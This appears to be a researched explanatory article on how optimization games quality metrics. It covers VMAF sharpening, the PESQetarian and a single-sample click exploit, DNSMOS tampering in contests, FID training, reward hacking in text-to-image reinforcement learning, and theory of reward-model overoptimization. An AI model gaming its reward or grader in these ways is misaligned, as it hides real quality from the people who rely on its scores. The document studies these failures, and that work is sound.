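Li also checked that the cap did no harm in ordinary use. On two collections of rated videos, one with compression and scaling and the other with compression only, the correlation with viewers' ratings stayed the same, and typical scores fell by one to three points. The result also shows a limit of validating metrics by correlation. Standard VMAF and NEG differ by 65 points on the equalized frame, but their correlations matched here because neither collection contained enhanced video.

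### Getting past the cap

Siniukov and colleagues, also from the Moscow group, ran a much larger test the next year on 618 videos, including professional footage, amateur recordings and computer graphics. They tried about ten kinds of filter and used a genetic algorithm to choose the settings for each video. The most effective filter was a form of histogram equalization that works on small areas separately and limits the change in each. It raised VMAF by 50.2 percent in the median video and by 218.8 percent in the most extreme one.

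The largest gain, 218.8 percent, came from comparing an uncompressed original with its filtered version. Two copies of the same video score about 100, so this gain means a score above 300, which is possible only with the cut-off at 100 disabled. With the cut-off on, a pristine video has almost no room to gain, and filtering can raise the score substantially only for compressed video that starts well below 100, as in the rise from 68 to 74 in 2019. Siniukov and colleagues also repeated the test with compression, at 2 to 10 megabits per second. The gains persisted and were generally larger at the higher rates.

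In a crowdsourced test, 114 participants made 1,584 choices between versions of six videos. They chose the original in 58.3 percent of its comparisons with filtered versions, even though filtering had raised VMAF by 46 percent on average. Siniukov and colleagues take this to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable. But a result near 50 percent could also occur if viewers saw a difference but disagreed about which version was better, or if they liked some filters and disliked others.

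The results by filter appear mixed. Viewers ranked a tone-mapping filter, which redistributes brightness across the picture, highest, above the untouched original. They ranked a combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which adjusts the mid-tones, lowest. The two raised VMAF by an average of 37.0 and 34.6 percent, respectively. VMAF therefore rose by nearly the same amount for the versions viewers liked most and least, and it was no longer informative on filtered video like this. For most of the filters, the score rose while quality either stayed the same (inflation) or fell (reversal). Six videos are too few to tell how often each occurs.

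NEG was more resistant, but sharpening with gamma correction before compression still raised it by 5.93 percent on average and 23.6 percent at most. The increase exceeded 5 percent in 15 of 22 videos. The formula for VIF suggests that this happens because the cap applies only where the gain exceeds 1, and compression has already pushed the gain below 1 in much of the picture. If compression alone leaves the earlier example region with a gain of 0.7, and sharpening first leaves it with 0.9, then VIF rises from 0.65 to 0.89, ignoring added noise, and the cap doesn't apply in either case.

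Some of that increase may reflect a real improvement, since sharpening that offsets a later blur can bring the result closer to the original. Judging from example frames, Siniukov and colleagues found that videos tuned for NEG looked better than those tuned for standard VMAF. Their viewer test covered only the videos tuned for standard VMAF, so it is unclear how much of the 5.93 percent was inflation.

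Distortions other than added contrast can also raise the score. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) further trained three neural codecs for still images, using NEG as the only measure of picture quality. (A codec is an encoder together with the decoder that turns the compressed file back into a picture.) When they trained only the decoder of one codec, its NEG score for brightness rose from 79.8 to 85.1, but PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 decibels. This means the typical pixel error grew from about 7 brightness levels to about 52, out of 255. The other two decoders showed the same pattern, with PSNR falling to 20.9 and 13.6. Horizontal lines, ringing and checkerboard patterns appeared in the pictures. Fingscheidt and colleagues inspected the pictures themselves instead of using a panel of viewers, but that hardly matters for faults this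 obvious.

The cap on contrast doesn't address faults like these. DLM comes from a metric that measures both lost detail and added impairments, but v0 uses only the lost-detail part, so it has no feature devoted to patterns that weren't in the original. VIF and DLM also depend on local variation and ignore average brightness. Uniform brightening or darkening would therefore sharply lower PSNR but leave NEG unchanged, which may explain some of the collapse.

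Training the encoder alone did less damage, lowering PSNR by about two to three decibels. Fingscheidt and colleagues could also prevent the worst of the damage with little sacrifice. When NEG made up 80 percent of the quality measure, and squared error and a multi-scale version of SSIM made up 10 percent each, the first decoder kept a PSNR of 31.1 decibels and still reached a NEG score of 81.8.

### VMAF v1 and the new sharpening mode

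Netflix released VMAF v1 in June 2026. Bampis and colleagues report that it limits enhancement gain by default, whereas v0 users had to know about NEG and select it. The new models also include the second part of the DLM metric, which measures added impairments and was missing from v0. Bampis and colleagues explain that v0 was too lenient on blockiness, but the addition might also catch the lines and checkerboards produced by decoders trained on NEG.

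New tests are needed to show how well this works. The attacks by Siniukov and colleagues and by Fingscheidt and colleagues targeted v0, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for v1, which uses different features. Sharpening a picture before compression can probably still raise its score, because the cap is set at the original's level of detail and compression softens the picture below that level. Researchers are meanwhile relying on the new scores. *JEVQA* (2026) used v1 to grade 1,936 encodes and treated the results as ground truth for another quality model, which will learn any errors v1 makes.

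Encoder developers have gone back to sharpening. SVT-AV1 is a faster AV1 encoder from the Alliance for Open Media. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, a change to its code proposed by the developers Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner, adds a setting that applies an unsharp mask to the brightness of each frame before encoding. Its stated purpose is "to improve VMAF without running the VMAF model at encode time". The project has since merged the change, according to *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* on the news site StreamingMeme.

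Unlike a plain filter, the new mode adjusts the strength of the sharpening to the frame's texture and the level of compression. It also sharpens noisy frames less and limits the change to any one pixel, so that sharpening strong edges doesn't lower PSNR too much. The setting still exists to raise a score, though these limits may well keep the picture pleasant. The gain will also depend on which version of VMAF the user runs, just as libaom's tuned encode scored higher than the ordinary one under standard VMAF and lower under NEG.

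Some researchers now treat a gap between VMAF and NEG scores as a warning sign. *A Tri-Dynamic Preprocessing Framework for UGC Video Compression* (2025) reports both scores and attributes a rival method's better VMAF results to a "slight hack" of the metric. Comparing the scores is useful, but a method's developers have an interest in explaining a rival's lead this way, and a gap shows only that the video was enhanced, not that viewers disliked it.

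### Appearance or compression?

Defenders of the tuning modes can reply that sharpening sometimes improves a picture. The viewers who preferred tone-mapped video to the original are evidence for this, and Li concedes the point in the memo. If a broadcaster's sharpening pleases its audience, a metric that gives the video a lower score for it is inaccurate for that audience.

The disagreement is partly about what raters should judge. Some enhancement counts as an improvement if raters are asked which of two videos looks better, but all of it counts as damage if they are asked which is closer to the original. Netflix has reasons to prefer asking about closeness to the original. In an interview on the podcast The VideoVerse, Li spoke of preserving the creative intent of professionally made films, down to the film grain, and Bampis and colleagues give the same reason for turning the cap on by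 default. A site that hosts phone videos has no director's intent to protect and may reasonably prefer to ask which video looks better.

Fora Soft gives the usual advice, which is to use standard VMAF to predict how delivered video will look and NEG to compare encoders. In Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* (2020), the consultant Jan Ozer similarly suggested standard VMAF for everyday settings and NEG for judging preprocessing or codecs.

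VMAF still predicts viewers' opinions as well as any available metric when the video hasn't been tuned to raise its VMAF score. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) compared metrics with viewers' ratings at different viewing distances and screen brightnesses, and two variants of VMAF were among the best performers.

The advice fails when someone uses standard VMAF to decide how much to enhance. An engineer who raised the contrast until VMAF stopped rising would go much too far, since Siniukov and colleagues found that most videos with gains above 50 percent looked worse. NEG would not help either, because it tends to lower the score for enhancement whether or not viewers like it. Neither version can show where sharpening stops improving the video, so an engineer enhancing video for an audience has to test it with viewers. Ozer recommended adding viewer tests to any comparison of codecs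 or preprocessing, and Siniukov and colleagues concluded that a benchmark without them should not use VMAF or NEG as its only measure of quality.

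## What happens when a model is trained on the metric that grades it?

Engineers chose the contrast filters that raised VMAF, but training can find such tricks without anyone looking for them. Engineers adjust a network's weights over thousands of steps to maximize a metric, and the network ends up making whatever changes raise the score. The results so far range from speech that nobody can understand to image generators whose pictures people prefer to those the generators made before training.

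### Eleven metrics, four tasks

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, compared full-reference metrics by training networks on them. As a simpler first check, they started with pure noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels to minimize the metric's distance from the original photograph. The score improved greatly for all 17 metrics. Optimizing a few of them, including DISTS and a multi-scale version of SSIM, recovered the original, but optimizing many others produced an image that looked worse than the starting one.

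Ding and colleagues trace this to information that the metrics discard. Many metrics convert both images into features $\phi$ and measure the distance between the features:

$$D(x, y) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert.$$

If $\phi$ discards information, many images $y$ have the same features as the original $x$. The distance is zero for all of them, including the ugly ones, and gradient descent may arrive at any of them. GMSD is an extreme case. It compares the strength of edges across the two images, ignoring brightness, and measures how unevenly the edge differences are spread, so a large distortion that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score.

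After dropping the weakest metrics and the near-duplicates, Ding and colleagues had eleven left. They trained 44 networks, one for each combination of metric and task. The four tasks were removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small pictures, and compression. They first trained each network to minimize the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels, and then trained it further on its assigned metric. On new photographs, 43 of the 44 networks ranked first for their task on the metric they were trained on.

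To find out which of the eleven networks was best at each task, the team asked 25 people to choose between their outputs. The viewers saw 4,400 pairs made from 20 photographs, with the original alongside, and at least five people judged each pair. They liked the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS best for three of the tasks. For removing noise, they preferred the ones trained on multi-scale SSIM and on mean absolute error. Viewers ranked many of the networks trained on more sophisticated metrics below the one trained on mean absolute error. Every network had started with training on mean absolute error, so further training on those metrics seems to have made the outputs worse. The comparison isn't perfect, because the mean-absolute-error network that viewers saw had also had a second round of training.

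A metric's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted how well it would work as a training target. VSI, which gives more weight to the parts of a picture that attract attention, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human ratings on TID2013, a standard collection of distorted photographs, the highest of the ten metrics tested. But on pairs of outputs from the trained networks, VSI agreed with only 47 to 58 percent of people's choices, depending on the task, and guessing would get 50 percent. LPIPS had a correlation of only 0.67 on TID2013 but agreed with 66 to 83 percent of the choices. Part of its lead comes from the networks trained on LPIPS itself, which it ranked first and which people also happened to like.

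The faults in the pictures matched the kinds of error that the metrics fail to penalize. Optimizing for three metrics that rely heavily on edge strength, including VSI, produced ringing, or false ripples beside real edges. Optimizing for another metric left white dots. Optimizing for VIF, a component of VMAF, exaggerated contrast, as expected from the encoder results. Some of these faults do not occur in the standard collections of rated images, so validation on those collections could not have revealed them.

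### The PESQetarian

Speech enhancement programs remove background noise from recordings, and for two decades their developers have mostly graded them with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality). PESQ is a formula that compares the processed recording with a clean reference to predict the rating listeners would give. The ITU standardized it in 2001 and has since withdrawn it in favour of its successor, POLQA, but researchers still use PESQ to decide which system is state of the art.

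de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained a network of about 30 million weights to maximize PESQ. The formula includes steps that have no usable gradient, so they used a slightly modified version that does. For comparison, they trained the same network to minimize squared error. On a standard test set, the noisy recordings had an average PESQ of 1.97. The squared-error network raised this to 2.78 and the PESQ-trained one, the "PESQetarian", to 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art.

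POLQA gave the opposite result. It rated the noisy recordings 3.11, the squared-error network's output 3.87, and the PESQetarian's output 1.46. In a small listening test, ten audio experts heard ten of the recordings and also rated the PESQetarian lowest, below the noisy speech it was supposed to clean up. Its output contained high-pitched artifacts. A speech recogniser made about as many errors on it as on the noisy input (8.5 percent of words against 8.3), so the network had damaged how the speech sounded but left the words recognisable.

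De Oliveira and colleagues looked for other flaws in PESQ by training another network to raise the score while distorting the speech as much as possible. The network learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The team then replaced only the first audio sample of each noisy recording with the number 666. This raised the average PESQ to 3.46, enough for fourth place on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

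The trick works because PESQ begins by matching the loudness of the two recordings, which it measures by summing the squares of all the samples. A huge click dominates the sum, so PESQ gets the level of the rest of the recording badly wrong and greatly underestimates the noise. PESQ doesn't detect the click itself because it then cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and fades each one in from zero, which multiplies the first sample, where the click is, by zero. A more robust measure of loudness closed this loophole without changing PESQ much otherwise, but it didn't help against the PESQetarian, which exploited other loopholes.

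Neither network was given any information about these weaknesses. De Oliveira and colleagues caution that a network may find different weaknesses, or none, depending on the settings and the random numbers it starts from.

### Predictors of listeners' ratings

PESQ is an old formula, and one might hope that a modern predictor trained on people's ratings would be harder to exploit. Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, built a good one. It needs no clean reference recording, and its rank correlation with listeners' ratings averaged 0.91 over three test sets. They then used it to train speech enhancement networks with the objective

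$$L = \alpha L_{\text{spec}} + (1-\alpha)(1-q)^2.$$

Here $q$ is the predicted quality, from 0 to 1, and $L_{\text{spec}}$ measures how far the output's spectrum is from that of the clean recording. The network learns only to match the clean recording when $\alpha = 1$, and only to raise $q$ when $\alpha = 0$. Close and colleagues trained eleven networks across this range and had 16 people rate a few of the results on a five-point scale.

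| Recording | Predicted quality | PESQ | Listeners' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 | 4.50 | not rated |
| Noisy | 0.58 | 1.97 | 3.67 |
| Enhanced, α = 1 | 0.65 | 2.99 | 4.42 |
| Enhanced, α = 0.9 | 0.68 | 2.93 | 4.25 |
| Enhanced, α = 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| Enhanced, α = 0.1 | 0.76 | 2.37 | 3.94 |
| Enhanced, α = 0 | 0.88 | 1.43 | not reported |

When the network was trained only to raise the predictor's score, the score rose far above that of clean speech, but the output became meaningless sound. A standard measure of intelligibility fell from 0.92 for the noisy input to 0.41 for the output. The published listening-test ratings do not include this network.

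The mixed versions failed less dramatically, but all three scored higher than the network trained without the predictor and sounded worse to listeners. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the predicted quality was already slightly above that of clean speech, so the score had saturated, and listeners liked the result a little less than that network's output. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the score was much higher, but listeners rated the result no better than the noisy input. They preferred $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 0.5$, so the ratings do not fall steadily, although listeners heard only three recordings of each version.

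The fault was a faint speech-like sound that the networks added in the first half-second, where these recordings usually have a short silence. The sound grew stronger as the predictor's share of the objective increased. Close and colleagues think that the predictor had learned from its training data to associate such a sound with high ratings, and that the enhancement networks learned to produce it.

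Adding even a small share of the ordinary objective raised PESQ substantially, from 1.43 at $\alpha = 0$ to 2.37 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Comparing the output with a clean recording rules out most of the strange outputs that a no-reference predictor would score highly. A small share of squared error and SSIM similarly kept the neural codecs trained on VMAF NEG from ruining their pictures.

Similar failures have occurred in competitions. An earlier system from Close's group, trained to raise its score on the widely used predictor DNSMOS, ranked first on DNSMOS in the CHiME-7 contest but last in the listening test held for the entries that advanced. The organizers' analysis, *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024), found that only one of the four methods tested with listeners improved overall quality over the untreated recordings. It also found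 that several learned predictors correlated only weakly with the listeners' ratings. Optimization cannot explain all of this, because most entries had not trained on DNSMOS.

*SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026) reports that some submissions to another contest had unusually high overall DNSMOS scores that did not match how they sounded. The organizers changed the official metric to a different version of DNSMOS, on which the outliers showed no corresponding gain. At least one team described in its report how it had altered its finished recordings to raise their DNSMOS score from 2.83 to 4.18.

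Altering finished recordings gives milder results than training a model. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on the outputs of seven systems from a third contest, URGENT 2026. They added a signal to each recording and adjusted that signal by gradient descent to raise the scores from four predictors at once, with a penalty for straying from the original. At the gentler of two settings, one predictor's score rose by more than a point on its five-point scale, and the other three rose by 0.12 to 0.52.

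Eleven listeners compared the versions side by side on a 100-point scale. They scored the altered recordings 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than the originals, well within the margin of error, while two different systems were 8.5 points apart. This is a clear case of inflation, because the predicted scores rose a lot while quality stayed about the same. The penalty probably explains why quality didn't get worse, as it did for Close and colleagues. It kept the altered recordings close to speech that was already good, whereas a network trained only on a predictor has no such constraint.

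Changes that don't damage the sound can still harm other entrants in a contest. In URGENT 2026, only the top six systems went on to the listening test. Ochiai and colleagues calculate that their method would have moved the organizers' baseline system from 13th place to sixth on the leaderboard they studied, pushing out a system whose developers had made a real improvement.

### Turning FID into a training objective

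In all these cases the metric scores one output at a time. FID, which grades a whole set of images, is much harder to train on. Inception describes each image by 2,048 numbers, so the covariance matrix in the FID formula has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A training step typically uses a batch of at most a thousand or so images, which is too few to estimate that many entries. With 1,024 images, the estimated matrix shows no variation in half of the directions. Yang and colleagues trained on single batches anyway, and their generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

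Their larger pool of recent images solves this, and it comes in two versions. The first keeps a queue of features from recently generated images. At each step the generator makes 1,024 new images, and their features replace the oldest ones in the queue. The program computes FID over the whole queue but treats the old features as constants, so gradients flow only through the new images. A queue of 50,000 brought FID down to 0.89. Longer queues worked less well because they hold out-of-date features from earlier versions of the generator.

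The other version stores no features and keeps running averages instead. Let $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ be the mean feature vector of the new batch and $M_{\text{batch}}$ the mean of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose. Then

$$\mu_t = \beta \mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}},$$

and the covariance follows as $\Sigma_t = M_t - \mu_t \mu_t^{T}$. With $\beta = 0.999$, each new batch contributes a thousandth of the average. This version reached an FID of 0.81 with the same small generator. A larger generator with longer training reached the 0.72 mentioned earlier, against 1.68 for real validation photographs. It was a one-step generator, which produces an image in a single pass through the network, whereas most multi-step rivals need a hundred passes or more.

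### Better images, and a score that improved more

Unlike the speech networks, these generators improved. Yang and colleagues judged that the pictures looked better after training on FID alone. They also took a generator designed to work in many steps and ran it for just one. It produced no sensible images and had an FID of 292. After training on FID, it made recognisable pictures in one step, with some artifacts and an FID of 0.77. FID must therefore carry a good deal of information about what photographs look like.

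The team also ran a human study, but on generators trained on Fréchet distances from three encoders (networks that turn images into features), including Inception, rather than on FID alone. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of nine-picture grids. In all three families of generators, voters preferred the version after this training to the version before it. They still preferred real photographs to the best generator, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. These votes confirm that FID has saturated.

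Measuring the same Fréchet distance with other encoders helps estimate how much of the drop in FID was real improvement. Training the small generator on FID alone cut its distance from real images by 76 percent when measured with Inception, but by only 10 to 38 percent with five other encoders. The gap suggests that the images did improve, but much less than the drop in FID implies. The exact amount is uncertain because none of these distances is a human rating.

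The next table compares generators that started out identical and were then each trained on one encoder. The last column shows each generator's distance from the training photographs, divided by the distance for real validation photographs. Both distances are measured with CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions and was not used to train any of the generators.

| Encoder used in training | FID | Distance under CLIP |
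|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| Masked autoencoder | 6.42 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.8 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.0 |

Among the trained generators, the two columns give exactly opposite rankings. SigLIP may lead under CLIP partly because both learned from pictures and captions. But the sample images fit the general trend. Yang and colleagues found that the generator with the best FID did not make the best-looking images, and that those trained on newer encoders drew objects with better structure. Training on three of those newer encoders made the generator's FID worse than it was before, so a team that relied on FID would have discarded the improvements. The researchers judged the images' appearance themselves, and a vote on these particular generators would make that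 judgment firmer.

In a harsher test, Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 100 times its usual value and also optimized the Inception Score, an older metric that rewards varied pictures that Inception can classify with confidence. The generator's Inception Score reached 660, nearly three times that of real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and the average distance across six encoders rose to nearly four times its starting value. Optimizing the same metric from the same starting generator can thus make pictures better or worse, depending on how aggressive the optimization is.

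### Rewards for text-to-image models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used it to train one such model, Janus-Pro, with three different rewards. HPS is a reward model fitted to people's choices between generated images. GDino is an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture. ORM is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

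Training on a reward raised that reward's score and usually the scores of similar metrics, but scores of other kinds fell. Training on GDino or ORM lowered the scores for looks and human preference. Training on HPS raised the scores for looks but lowered those for following the prompt, and the metrics in that run began to collapse after about 1,200 of the roughly 3,000 steps. HPS also led to vivid, oversaturated colours, while GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with one object in the middle.

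Hong and colleagues also combined HPS with GDino as a reward. Progress was steadier and the gains were more moderate, but the colours were still too strong. Under every reward, including the combination, the model drew malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see why no reward prevented this, they collected 202 pairs of images. People judged one image in each pair to be clean and the other to contain a malformed object. They checked which image each reward scored higher. The table shows results for the three training rewards, two other existing metrics, and ArtifactReward, which the team built for the purpose. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

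| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

All eight existing metrics tested fell between 39 and 68 percent. GDino and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, and otherwise usually favored the clean one. Training on them therefore put almost no pressure on the model to avoid malformed objects. HPS always scored one image higher, but its choices were barely better than chance. MANIQA came last, although it had the lowest average gain in Antsiferova and colleagues' benchmark of pixel attacks. A metric's resistance to pixel tampering is evidently no guide to whether it can detect an extra arm.

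ArtifactReward is a general vision-language model that receives an image and the question of whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is the probability of answering "no", as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" together:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The team used an automatic procedure to reword the question until the model's answers best matched the labels on about 200 images. They did not retrain the model. They don't state whether those images were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80 percent may be somewhat too high.

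It is harder to say whether the training made the pictures better or worse overall, because no people rated them. Hong and colleagues used other AI judges, chiefly GPT-4o, which graded the pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and looks. For the smaller version of Janus-Pro, with about a billion weights, training on each reward raised the overall grade. If GPT-4o was right, this is inflation, because the pictures did improve but the rewards overstated the gain. For the larger and better version, training on HPS alone raised the grade for looks from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and the overall grade fell slightly. That suggests a reversal, and it seems plausible that a model with fewer obvious faults to fix would suffer one first.

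Training the larger model on HPS and GDino together gave an overall grade of 0.52, compared with 0.45 and 0.47 when each was used alone and 0.47 before training. The combination still left the malformed objects in place. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the larger model's realism grade to 0.66 but made its images somewhat less attractive. GPT-4o also graded these images, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the vision-language model behind ArtifactReward.

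In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on CLIP alone, using it to score how well each picture fits its prompt. CLIP predicted people's choices between images only 60 percent of the time. The team also tracked three better predictors: HPS, which was right 73 percent of the time, and ICT and HP, which were each right about 88 percent of the time. After 200 steps, CLIP's score had risen by 3.4 percent and the other three had hardly moved, which looks like mostly harmless inflation. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3 percent and ICT 6.2 percent, while HPS had fallen by 2.8 percent and HP by 4.4 percent. Ba and colleagues treat ICT, like CLIP, as a measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, and HPS and HP as measures of human preference. ICT's rise suggests the pictures were still improving in the second half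 of training, while HP's fall suggests they were getting worse. Because ICT and HP predict people's choices about equally well, only people's ratings of these pictures could show which is right.

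## How much optimization can a judge take before its score misleads?

Yang and colleagues' image generators improved when trained moderately on FID, but produced unnatural colours and artifacts when trained on it aggressively. The result therefore depends on how heavily a system is optimized, and researchers have tried to measure how much optimization makes a judge unreliable. But a score can mislead long before quality starts to fall, as a small model shows.

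### A wrong ranking although nothing got worse

The earlier description of a score as true quality plus an error can be written as $s = q + e$. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the score has a respectable correlation of 0.71 with quality.

If we generate 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, the winner's score averages $1.41 \times 2.51 = 3.55$, because the score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ and the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. Half of that score is error, so the winner's quality averages only 1.77.

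Suppose a rival team raises its system's average quality by 2.0 without optimizing for the judge's score. The judge's errors on that system still average zero, so its average score also rises by 2.0. The judge scores the first system higher, 3.55 to 2.0, but careful human raters would prefer the second, 2.0 to 1.77. The judge would misrank any such rival with a real gain between 1.77 and 3.55, even though both systems have improved.

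But quality can't fall in this model, however large $n$ becomes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. With both averages at zero and variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Expected quality rises with the score in a straight line. A worse judge makes the line flatter (doubling the error's standard deviation lowers the slope from 1/2 to 1/5), but the slope stays positive. Independent normal error therefore inflates scores but never makes a higher score predict lower quality.

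### What makes quality fall

Adding a few outputs of a kind the judge never saw in training produces a reversal. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a pattern that the judge overrates, so it scores 8 although its quality is −3. An ordinary output almost never scores 8, so one of these outputs wins whenever it appears.

| Outputs generated | Chance that a trick output wins | Average score | Average quality |
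|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −1.05 |

The judge's score keeps rising while quality peaks at around 50 outputs and then falls below its starting point. Validation might well miss the problem, because a random sample of 500 outputs would have a 61 percent chance of containing no trick outputs.

If the trick outputs were no worse than average, quality would still fall after its peak, but only back to where it began. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something huge, usually only one of them is huge.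 So if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, a huge score almost always means a huge error, and the expected quality of outputs that score above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is thin enough, expected quality instead grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. The other model's scores for random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The team also searched directly for high-scoring strings, and the best one found scored only about two points above average. This suggests thin tails,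 although a search can't cover every possible string.

Yet language models trained on reward models do get worse, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depend on output quality. One of their examples shows that, when they do, even unbiased, thin-tailed errors can cause a reversal. In the example, quality is standard normal, and the judge scores outputs exactly right unless their quality is between −1 and 1, in which case its error has a standard deviation of 2. Average quality is about 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, but only about 0.34 among those that score above 3, because most of those are middling outputs with large positive errors.

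### Measuring how far a system has moved

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers usually measure how far the system's outputs have moved from those of the original. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the original system produces output $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimized system produces it with probability $\pi(y)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

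The KL divergence of the new system from the old one is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows as the new system concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely produced. If a system used to choose evenly between two answers and now always gives the first, the divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

For best-of-n selection there is a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the original system's outputs that score below the chosen one. For a random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, the chance that all $n$ fall below a given $u$ is $u^n$, so the density of the winner's position is $nu^{n-1}$, and

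$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 3.6 nats for $n = 100$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Each further increase in distance requires many times more outputs.

The formula assumes that outputs almost never repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. A system with two equally likely answers behaves this way because it can at most settle on one of them. The formula is therefore safer to use for long texts than for short answers.

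### Gao and colleagues' curves

Fitting a curve to true quality would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion weights as a stand-in for human raters. They called it the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. The gold judge compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against each smaller judge and checked the results with the gold judge.

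They write distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and set the starting gold score to zero. The gold score then closely follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much real quality the judge delivers at first, and $\beta$ how quickly its guidance goes wrong.

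Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The first curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak and the second at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance.

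For a hypothetical judge with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which is a KL of 4 nats, or about 147 outputs. The gold score is still 0.95 with 1,000 outputs and 0.66 with 60,000. It returns to zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million outputs. On a curve like this, moderately overshooting the best $n$ lowers the gold score only slightly. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL distances, because KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55.

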